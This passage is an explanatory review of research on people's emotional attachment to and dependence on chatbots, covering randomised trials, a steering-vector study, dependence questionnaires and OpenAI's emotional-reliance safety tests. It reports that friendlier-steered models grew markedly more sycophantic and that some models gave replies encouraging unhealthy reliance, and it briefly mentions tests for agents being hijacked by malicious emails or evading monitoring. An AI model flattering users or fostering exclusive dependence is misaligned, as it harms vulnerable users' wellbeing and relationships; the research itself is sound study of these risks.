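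Shorter experiments have had more favourable results for chatbots. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes one in which a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic bot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Participants who had such conversations daily for a week also benefited. These results are compatible with the French one if a chat brings relief that evening but replaces something better over a month. AISI, which has also randomised exposure over a month, reported a similar contrast between immediate and lasting effects.

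None of these experiments fully explains the heavy users in the MIT trial. The French participants talked to AI because researchers asked them to, whereas the heavy users chose to keep talking to it. People who seek out a chatbot may get more comfort from it than reluctant participants do, or it may harm them more.

### Searching conversations without reading them

Phang and colleagues wanted to know how often ChatGPT users show emotional involvement when no experimenter is giving them tasks. OpenAI had the conversations, but having staff read them would have invaded users' privacy. The team therefore used automated classifiers, in which a language model answers fixed questions about a transcript.

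The system has 25 classifiers in two layers. The first five are broad and cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence on the chatbot for emotional support. A positive answer to one of them triggers the narrower classifiers linked to it. Twelve of these are about the user, such as whether the user seeks support or expresses affection. Six are about the chatbot, such as whether it calls the user by a pet name like "honey", and two are about an exchange between them. A conversation about a recipe would normally get five negative answers, so the model would skip the other 20 questions. Skipping questions in this way makes it practical to process millions of conversations.

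The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million English conversations. They stored the labels with each user's internal identifier but did not keep the text of the conversations. For each user, they calculated the share of conversations that triggered each classifier.

Because of this privacy protection, nobody could check whether a surprising result came from the model misreading a joke. The team had tested each classifier on only a small set of examples, and regards the output as describing general patterns rather than individuals precisely. Errors matter most when the behaviour being measured is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 shows real dependence, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged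 conversations would show real dependence. Long conversations also give a classifier more chances to make a mistake, a bias that the researchers tried to correct in a separate analysis.

The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers had flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. People may switch to voice when they want company, so this difference does not show that voice makes them emotional.

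The main analysis compared "power users" of ChatGPT's voice feature with a random sample of people who used the feature. Each day, the researchers identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, and they kept following anyone who had ever made that list. They tracked about 6,000 of these power users over three months.

An 11-question pop-up survey went to both groups in November 2024 and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. The researchers linked the replies to the same accounts and found that the classifiers' results correlated with what users reported about themselves. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group held the first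 two views. The comparison is limited because people chose whether to reply, and because the pop-up appeared only on the website, while the voice feature had started out on phones.

Most people in the sample used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, while a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. Phang and colleagues conclude that researchers should study particular groups of users as well as averages for the whole platform.

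Their sample can't show what share of the public is in that small group. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users, so the 6,000 power users were about one in 67,000. The comparison group included only people who used voice. OpenAI later published an estimate for its users in general. The concentration in a small group suggests another reason why the trial might have found no effect of its conditions. If one user in a hundred is at serious risk, a group of 109 would contain about one such person, and the group's average would hardly change if that person came to harm.

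OpenAI staff co-wrote both papers, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same logs. But the company released the classifiers' prompts, so other developers could use them to analyze conversations with their own chatbots.

### What a high dependence score means

The trial's outcomes all came from questionnaires, some of them designed for other purposes. To measure socialising, Fang and colleagues used a scale developed for older people, which counts the relatives and friends someone sees or could turn to for help. That number may not change much in four weeks, even if a person starts spending every evening with a chatbot.

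Their measure of emotional dependence adapts questions from research on people who depend too heavily on another person, replacing that person with the chatbot. The problematic-use scale was written for ChatGPT but borrows ideas, such as being unable to stop, from research on addiction. Borrowed questions can change meaning when they are asked about a chatbot. Always needing a partner to be available may be a sign of anxiety about the relationship, but a user might give the same answer about a chatbot because they have a deadline.

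*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) compared such scales with people's own accounts. The study surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, 74 of whom agreed that they were dependent on AI. The table gives the median answers of these 74 and of the other 216 to some of the statements, on a scale where 1 is the strongest disagreement.

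| Statement | Scale | People who called themselves dependent | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" | 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | 1 to 4 | 3 | 1 |
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 |

The first two statements come from the MIT trial's dependence scale, and the third from its problematic-use scale. On every dependence scale in the survey, even the people who called themselves dependent scored on the "disagree" side overall.

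Their own descriptions explain the mismatch. They turned to a chatbot first for almost any question, used it to save effort, and had it do schoolwork, make decisions and sometimes calm them down. Many felt that their skills were fading as a result. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. As a group, they typically opened a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for other participants, but the length of their sessions did not differ significantly. A researcher who recorded only minutes of use, the main measure of exposure in the MIT trial, could miss this frequent use.

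Milton and colleagues conclude that existing scales do not fit how young adults experience dependence. That is true of dependence in their broad sense, but the low scores are not necessarily a fault in a scale meant to measure *emotional* dependence. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT should score low on such a scale. Answers to the statements in the table also correlated with how dependent people considered themselves (0.39 to 0.50), so the scales captured part of what people meant by dependence. A low emotional score does not prove that someone uses AI in a healthy way.

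In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead built a scale from the experiences of people with strong attachments to AI. They interviewed 52 Chinese users, 35 of whom described their AI as a romantic partner and 17 as a friend. About half remarked on how human or alive the AI seemed, and some of these users added that they knew it was a program. A question about whether a chatbot has feelings could therefore miss people who know that it doesn't but respond as if it did. Nearly two-thirds described distress when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory of them. Most human relationships have no close equivalent to this kind of loss, so a scale adapted from research on those relationships might not cover it.

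The researchers turned these accounts into questions and tested them on 673 Chinese chatbot users. The result, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI), has 20 items in four groups:

- emotional realism, the feeling that the AI's care is genuine
- separation anxiety
- emotional investment
- romantic intimacy

Chen and colleagues report that the scale is reliable and that its scores differ as expected between groups of users. The people whose accounts informed the scale were aged 18 to 35 and mostly women, so it may work less well for other users, such as retired men.

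The HAABI is deliberately neutral about whether a bond is good or bad. That makes it less biased than a scale with "problematic" in its name, but it also means a high total is not evidence of harm. Someone could score highly on realism and investment while sleeping well and seeing friends as often as before. Of the four parts, separation anxiety is closest to emotional dependence because it measures distress at losing the chatbot.

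A high score on the older scales is just as ambiguous. People may agree that a chatbot must always be available because they find it useful, and they may become absorbed in it out of habit or because the task is interesting. Being unable to bear losing access is a stronger warning sign, but few people report it. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, the median answer to that statement was the lowest possible, even among people who called themselves dependent. When nearly everyone answers 1 on a five-point scale, a rise of 0.2 in the average could come entirely from one person in twenty moving from 1 to 5.

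Evidence of harm has to come from outside the questionnaire, for instance from what happens when people stop using the chatbot. In the French experiment, Fréget and colleagues planned to ask participants how much money they would want for giving up personal conversations with AI for a week. Participants might ask for a lot because they find the chatbot convenient or because stopping would distress them. Researchers could help distinguish these reasons by paying some participants to stop and recording their mood and how often they saw other people that week.

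## The UK AI Security Institute's studies of attachment to chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by AISI and the University of Oxford that adjusted one model in graded steps to behave more like a friend or more like a tool. Participants talked to the model for a month, and then the researchers took it away. The OpenAI and MIT trial compared a neutral voice with a more engaging one, but it did not adjust ChatGPT's friendliness in graded steps.

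The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Its friend-like versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, talked about themselves and showed interest in the user. The tool-like versions were formal and distant.

### How a steering vector works

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer of the model to the next. A trait such as friendliness corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that points in that direction. Researchers add a multiple of it at one layer while the model is running:

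new activations = old activations + λ × *v*

Here *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. Suppose the activations were only three numbers, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and *v* was (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). A dose of 0.5 would change the activations to (2.2, −0.9, 0.2), and a dose of −1 would change them to (1.6, −1.2, 1.1). The later layers then use the altered numbers, which makes the reply warmer or colder.

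To find *v*, the team used about 16,000 training examples, each with a friend-like and a tool-like reply to the same message. They left the model unchanged and adjusted only *v*, until adding it made the friend-like reply more probable and subtracting it made the tool-like reply more probable. In a check with 297 people, friendliness ratings rose steadily with the dose of *v*, and the replies remained coherent.

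Steering a single model isolates the effect of friendliness much better than comparing two products would. A companion app and ChatGPT differ in knowledge, speed, design and price, and they attract different users, so any of these could explain a difference in attachment. In the AISI trial, everyone used the same model, and steering within the trial's range changed its scores on most of 12 standard tests by no more than 2 to 5 per cent.

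Written instructions can also make a model friendlier, but users can override them. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a change of style, models with written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points.

Steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Its average sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, from −1 to 1, but some of the attachment it measured may still be a response to flattery and agreement instead of warmth. A developer who wanted to reduce attachment would need to know which of these caused it.

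### The month-long trial

The team recruited 2,028 UK adults through Prolific to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Between April and June 2025, 1,996 of them had at least one conversation with the model and 1,820 completed the study. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people on each. They also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

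The main analysis compares the two friend-like doses with the two tool-like doses and excludes the unsteered model. The reported effects are therefore differences between a deliberately warm model and a deliberately cold one. Making an ordinary chatbot neutral would probably have a smaller effect.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction they can separate, so that a gambler may want to play slot machines more while enjoying them less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder form of this separation in people who talked to a friendly AI.

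To measure liking, the researchers asked people after every conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. In the first session, people rated the friend-like versions 11 points more engaging than the tool-like ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had fallen by 62 per cent, to 4 points.

That figure describes the gap between the versions. Ratings of the friend-like versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the tool-like versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. Slightly more than half of the change in the gap therefore came from people liking the tool-like versions more.

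The main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Users of friend-like versions scored 6 points higher on average. Ratings rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with friendlier ones. A rough calculation from the published trend suggests the gap between friend-like and tool-like versions widened by about 3 points between the first week and the last.

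Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so the trial doesn't show whether attachment deepened steadily or people were reacting to the approaching end. Some participants may also have been sorry that a month's paid work was ending, but that would apply equally to every version and can't explain the gap between them.

The table shows other differences, in points on 100-point scales. The two columns come from separate random assignments.

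| Outcome | Friend-like minus tool-like model | Emotional minus political conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging, average over the month | 7.4 | 0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend | 14.5 | 5.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | 7.5 |

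How much users relied on the chatbot and shared personal thoughts with it depended more on the topic of conversation than on the chatbot's manner. Users who regularly brought their troubles to a chatbot could come to rely on it even if its developer made it less friendly.

People's attachment was strongest at a dose of 0.5 and weaker at 1, perhaps because a program that gushes or claims to have a life story makes people uncomfortable. Ordinary chatbots may be about as friendly as a chatbot at the dose that produced the strongest attachment. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the friendliness of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28.

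The team also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. Both rose for 45 per cent of people, while 23 per cent wanted the AI more but liked it less, which the team treats as a sign of dependency. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a friend-like version than among those who used a tool-like one, or one extra person for every 23. It was about 9 points more common, or one extra person for every 11, among people who had emotional conversations with a friend-like version than among those who had political conversations with a tool-like one.

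But not all of the 23 per cent became dependent. The method used only the direction of each trend, so a person whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone in real distress. Sadness also rose on average for everyone, including users of the coldest model.

### Saying goodbye

Ratings of sadness depend on how people interpret the question, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

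Of the people who had talked to the model for a month, 44 per cent said goodbye. Their average sadness score was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left straight away, which suggests that saying goodbye reflected some attachment.

After a month, 44 per cent of users said goodbye, compared with about 28 per cent of people in the single-session study, so the probability was a little over one and a half times as high. The paper describes the month-long users as twice as likely to say goodbye, but its figure of 2.02 is a ratio of odds. The 28 per cent is calculated from that ratio. The odds for month-long users were 0.44/0.56, or 0.79, and dividing by 2.02 gives odds of 0.39 for single-session users, which is a probability of 28 per cent.

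The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or the single-session study, so the difference is not firm evidence that repeated use caused more goodbyes. People who completed 20 sessions may have been more conscientious or more interested in AI. The 28 per cent is also a rough estimate of how many people may say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, since a single session leaves little time for attachment.

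Friend-like versions also did not produce significantly more goodbyes overall than tool-like ones. The rate was highest for moderately friendly models, but it also rose at the coldest setting. Some people may have wanted a final say after a month of curt replies. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. Goodbyes are therefore weaker evidence of affection than they first appear. The sadness ratings, which did differ between versions, better support the link with friendliness.

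### Effects on wellbeing

Friend-like versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than tool-like versions, though this benefit shrank over the month. Friend-like versions had no detectable effect on longer-term wellbeing. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact into scores for emotional and social health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

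These null results are more informative than those of the OpenAI and MIT trial, which could reliably detect only much larger differences. AISI's intervals are consistent with at most a small average benefit or harm from friendliness over four weeks.

Discussing emotions for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing policy did, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). But the emotional group was no worse off than people who had only a single session, while the policy group was slightly better off than them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take the place of something better rather than harm people directly. That interpretation depends on comparing two studies that did not randomly assign people between them. The French experiment, which randomly assigned some people to carry on as usual, found that personal conversations with AI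 made people lonelier.

The trial also changed what people believed about AI. Users of friend-like versions rated AI systems 11 points higher on how conscious they seem and 5 points higher on whether they really are conscious or have feelings. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on whether people believed AI really is conscious or has feelings.

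### The UK survey and the Character.AI outage

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, of whom 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Among those who had done so, 68 per cent had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and 5 per cent had used an app designed for companionship.

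The survey respondents are the same 2,028 people who signed up for the month-long trial. The margin of error for the 33 per cent is only about 2 points, but self-selection could cause a larger error, because people willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may already use AI more than other people do. The 33 per cent also includes anyone who sought comfort from a chatbot just once. The daily figure, which represents about 80 people, is a better indicator of possible dependence.

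American figures are similar. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 25 per cent of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports in which about 3 per cent of conversations involved such support. Many people evidently use AI for emotional support occasionally, but mostly use it for other things.

AISI also looked at what happens when heavy users suddenly lose access. It studied a Reddit forum of about 2.5 million members about Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. During an outage on 10 June, posts per hour rose to more than 30 times their average. Many posts during outages described anxiety, depression, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities.

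An outage is useful to researchers because users do not control its timing, but the posts about it come only from members who decide to write. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, so a thirtyfold surge is roughly 1,000 an hour. Even if a different person wrote each one, that is only one member in 2,500. The other members may have been just as upset, or may not have noticed the outage.

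Some posts during any outage are complaints or questions about when the service will return, and an outage at a popular game or a bank might produce a similar surge. People on a forum may also exaggerate or joke about withdrawal, and one joke can prompt more. The posts show that some users describe their distress in the language of addiction, but not how many users feel it, how long it lasts, or whether those users were already unwell. Researchers would need to survey a random sample of users before and after an outage to estimate that.

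Changes to a chatbot can upset people, as outages can. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their AI companion's personality.

### Whether AI support changes whom people turn to

Two papers from 2026, by largely the same researchers, argue that a little emotional support from AI makes people more likely to choose AI over humans later. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, published in June, argues for regulation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), published in August, reports the experiments.

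In two of those experiments, people recalled a recent emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute typed conversation with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

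Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to AI increases people's willingness to choose it again. Their counts suggest that the larger effect came from the human conversations, in which five minutes with a kind stranger made people more willing to choose human support. Before the conversation, 358 of the 529 people in the AI group (67.7 per cent) had already chosen AI, and the share rose by only about 2 points. In the human group, 258 of 415 people (62.2 per cent) had chosen AI, and the share fell by about 17 points. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so this comparison is rough, but it fits another result, that people found the human listener less judgmental than they had expected.

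The evidence for a shift towards AI is stronger in the month-long data, which come from the 981 participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Before and after the 28 days, they said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, a human or both.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
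| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The researchers randomised the kind of conversation, so the difference between the personal and non-personal groups is good evidence that personal conversations caused a shift. After a month of personal conversations, nearly three-quarters of people still said they would choose a human. These are stated preferences, and neither paper tracked whom people actually turned to.

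The June paper uses the same data as the August paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Its distinctive claim is that people unintentionally begin using a chatbot for emotional support while doing something else with it, such as drafting a tense email to a colleague. The best evidence for this comes from the open-ended group. Only 9.6 per cent of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, yet its preference for AI rose almost as much as that of the personal group, whose members were prompted to discuss personal matters.

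Shi and colleagues therefore want rules for companion apps to cover general-purpose chatbots too. They propose that chatbots notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, and that regulators limit how much a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations. AISI's trial gives some reason to doubt the second proposal, because memory had little effect on most outcomes even though participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them.

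AISI's data support the wider argument, with a different model and different participants. A month of emotional conversations raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points compared with a month of political ones. A single session had no clear effect a month later, so the preferences people stated right after a five-minute chat may not last either.

### Can four weeks reveal dependence?

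A summary of Gausen's talk on AISI's research describes "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues are more cautious, noting that severe dependency means pursuing something despite harm to one's health or livelihood. The trial did not find this, and they suggest the more likely danger is that chatbot use displaces better activities.

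The four-week trial showed that a model's manner affects how attached people feel, but it was probably too short to show dependence. Its design also made dependence hard to detect. The researchers set the schedule and paid people to keep to it, so nobody could reveal a growing need by talking for longer or at unusual hours. They also did not follow participants after access to the model ended. Someone who felt sad on the last day but soon forgot the AI would look the same in the data as someone who went looking for a replacement. Researchers could learn more by leaving the model available after the payments stopped and recording who came back, how often, and what they gave up to do so.

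One can also argue that this attachment is ordinary and harmless. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with them but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People also feel sad when a television series ends, and that is not usually considered a symptom. In good friendships, too, attachment grows while novelty fades. Kirk and colleagues reply that friends come to understand each other better, whereas their participants felt less understood by the AI over time, by about 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. This decline also occurred with the tool-like versions.

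This trial gives less support to the argument that attachment helps people, because friendlier models brought no measurable gain in wellbeing. But its participants were a cross-section of adults, most of whom presumably had someone else to talk to. Shi and colleagues point out that people often turn to AI when friends are asleep or busy, or when they fear being judged. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no support at all, and AISI did not randomly assign anyone to go without support. Kirk and colleagues also limit their conclusions to general-purpose chatbots, rather than systems trained to provide therapy.

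The same sampling makes the trial poor evidence about the people most at risk. Kirk and colleagues cite lawsuits over the deaths of young users, but their study admitted only adults, monitored their welfare and gave them a button to report harm. An average effect of zero under those conditions does not rule out serious harm to a teenager who talks to a companion app alone every night.

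## Developers' release tests for emotional reliance

AISI's trial took a month and tested one model. Developers change their chatbots too often to run such a trial on every version. OpenAI, for example, updated ChatGPT's everyday model in May, June and August 2026. Before a release, a developer can instead grade the model's replies in difficult conversations, which takes far less time and needs no participants.

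In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the concern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The test measures how the model replies to a user who shows signs of such attachment, not whether anyone becomes attached.

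### How OpenAI built the test

OpenAI wrote a guide to the signs of unhealthy attachment and to good and bad ways to respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the guide. OpenAI then assembled more than 1,000 conversations, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. The model under test replies to these conversations, and a second language model checks each reply against OpenAI's policy. The score is the share of replies that do not break the policy.

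In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people. In the approved reply, the chatbot is friendly but says it is there to add to human company, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to AIs easier. A reply agreeing that people are disappointing would presumably fail.

The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance 50.7 per cent of the time, and the 3 October version passed 97.6 per cent of the time, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The failure rate fell by 95 per cent, from 49.3 to 2.4 per cent.

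Two other measures improved less. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standard had become about 80 per cent less common in real conversations. Clinicians who reviewed 507 replies to difficult conversations found 42 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians' figure has a different baseline, so it is not strictly comparable. But the automated test probably gives the most favourable result of the three, because OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to grade it, while clinicians can also object to faults that the guides leave out.

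The clinicians also disagreed with one another. They reached the same verdict 71 to 77 per cent of the time on replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each approved a random 80 per cent of replies, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of them. A score of 97.6 per cent shows that the model follows OpenAI's standard closely, but experts would not all agree on which replies are acceptable.

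### Why a pass rate is not a rate of harm

OpenAI picked the conversations because they were hard, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A failure rate of 2.4 per cent therefore does not measure the share of ordinary replies that are bad or the share of users who come to harm.

OpenAI estimated that 0.03 per cent of messages, or 300 in every million, indicate potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If the model failed on 2.4 per cent of those, it would give roughly seven bad replies per million messages. The real number could be lower, because most of the 300 are probably easier to handle than the test cases, or higher, if people reveal their attachment in ways that OpenAI does not detect. Nobody knows how many bad replies it takes to harm someone.

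For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI also estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in a sample that resembled ordinary traffic. This estimate is a better guide to everyday behaviour than a set of hard cases, but it still measures the model's replies rather than their effects on users.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental health measures only check whether the model violated policy. This matters especially for reliance, because a model could score 100 per cent by giving every lonely person the same cold advice to see a friend. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) partly addresses the problem with an open benchmark, built with more than 80 licensed experts, that assesses helpfulness as well as safety across a wide range of mental health conversations. OpenAI ran it alongside the reliance test for two releases in October 2026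 (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026; *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

### Finding one user in 670

OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. By September 2026 the company had more than a billion weekly users. If the share had stayed the same, that would be at least 1.5 million people.

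As with the classifiers in the 2025 log study, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when the signal is this rare. If 0.15 per cent of a million users were affected, a hypothetical detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would find 1,350 real cases and raise 9,985 false alarms.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | 1,500 | 1,350 |
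| Not affected | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12 per cent, are truly affected. Whether that is good enough depends on how the company responds to a flag. A suggestion to take a break barely inconveniences a wrongly flagged user. Restricting flagged accounts would penalise about seven unaffected people for every affected one. For half of the flagged users to be truly affected, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.14 per cent.

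Rarity also distorts the estimate of how many people are affected. This detector flags 1.13 per cent of users, more than seven times the true share. An analyst who knew its error rates could correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.01134 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent.

The correction only works if the analyst knows the false alarm rate very precisely. Assuming a rate of 0.9 per cent gives an estimate that 0.26 per cent of users were affected, while assuming 1.1 per cent gives 0.04 per cent. An error of a tenth of a percentage point can therefore raise or lower the estimate by about three-quarters.

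OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. It did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimate, so outsiders cannot tell how far the true figure might be from 0.15 per cent. The estimate is best read as evidence that visible attachment is uncommon among ChatGPT's users, which fits the 2025 study of the company's logs.

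This kind of detector can only use what people type, so it will tend to miss people who consult ChatGPT about every decision but never express affection for it.

### From the last reply to every reply

By May 2026, OpenAI had changed the test but kept its name. The original used a fixed conversation, and the grader judged only the model's final reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a version in which a simulated user responds to each of the model's replies and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and the grader judges every reply. OpenAI made the change partly because models were scoring so high on some earlier tests that the results could no longer show improvement.

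The change means that old and new scores are not directly comparable. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 97.6 per cent on the new test, the same as the October version of GPT-5 on the old one, but one figure is a share of all replies and the other a share of final replies. A small failure rate per reply can add up over a conversation. If a model passes on 96.1 per cent of replies and its failures are independent, its chance of getting through 20 replies without a failure is 0.961²⁰, or about 45 per cent. More than half of such conversations would then contain at least one failure. With a pass rate of 98.9 per cent, about a fifth would. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make both shares smaller.

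The table gives the scores that OpenAI published in May and August 2026. The August figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

| Model | Published in May | Published in August |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6% | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.2% | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | | 98.9% |
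| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | | 96.1% |

Newer models do not always score better. GPT-5.5 Instant scored worse than the three models before it. Its updates recovered the loss, but scores fell again with the August models that replaced it. GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 3.9 per cent, three and a half times that of the model it replaced.

OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as largely comparable to its predecessor on these tests, apart from a statistically significant decline on self-harm. In May it also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 on emotional reliance, but that the difference was not statistically significant. The failure rate had risen about sevenfold, from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent. By a rough calculation, a gap that large would be significant with more than about 220 independent replies from each model. The test may contain many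 more replies than that, but replies within one conversation are not independent. Either way, the test seems too small to detect a large relative increase in failures, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a new model is as safe as the old one.

In both May and August, OpenAI also tried the new model on some real users and did not see more undesirable replies about emotional reliance. It promised to investigate why these results differed from its pre-release tests. If the live results are reliable, the declines in the pre-release tests may come from the way the simulated users behave.

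GPT-5.3 Instant scored 99.5 per cent in May and 98.7 per cent in August. OpenAI attributes such differences to random variation and to its use of the latest version of each older model. It also warns that its policies, graders and test conversations change over time, and advises readers not to compare scores published in different documents.

In August OpenAI also began publishing scores for users under 18. Its stricter standard for them bars the model from romantic role-play with teenagers and from presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1 per cent on emotional reliance under these rules and its predecessor scored 93.7 per cent, a difference that was not significant. The test uses some of OpenAI's hardest real examples, so the scores do not show how often the model fails in ordinary conversations with teenagers.

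GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated conversations and in the test for teenagers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not differ significantly from their predecessors in the simulated conversations. OpenAI also renamed the measure from "not_unsafe" to "safe", but it is still the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's rules.

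Later that month OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and follow up with users by text message, email and Slack. OpenAI's additional tests of dots covered hijacking by malicious emails, respect for restrictions and evasion of monitoring, but not emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra's results on emotional reliance give some reassurance about dots, but in those tests the simulated user was talking to a chatbot. People may grow attached in a different way to an agent that remembers their errands and writes to them first.

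### Tests from outside the company

OpenAI grades its own models against its own policy, so its scores cannot be used to compare them with other developers' chatbots. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, compared 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude.

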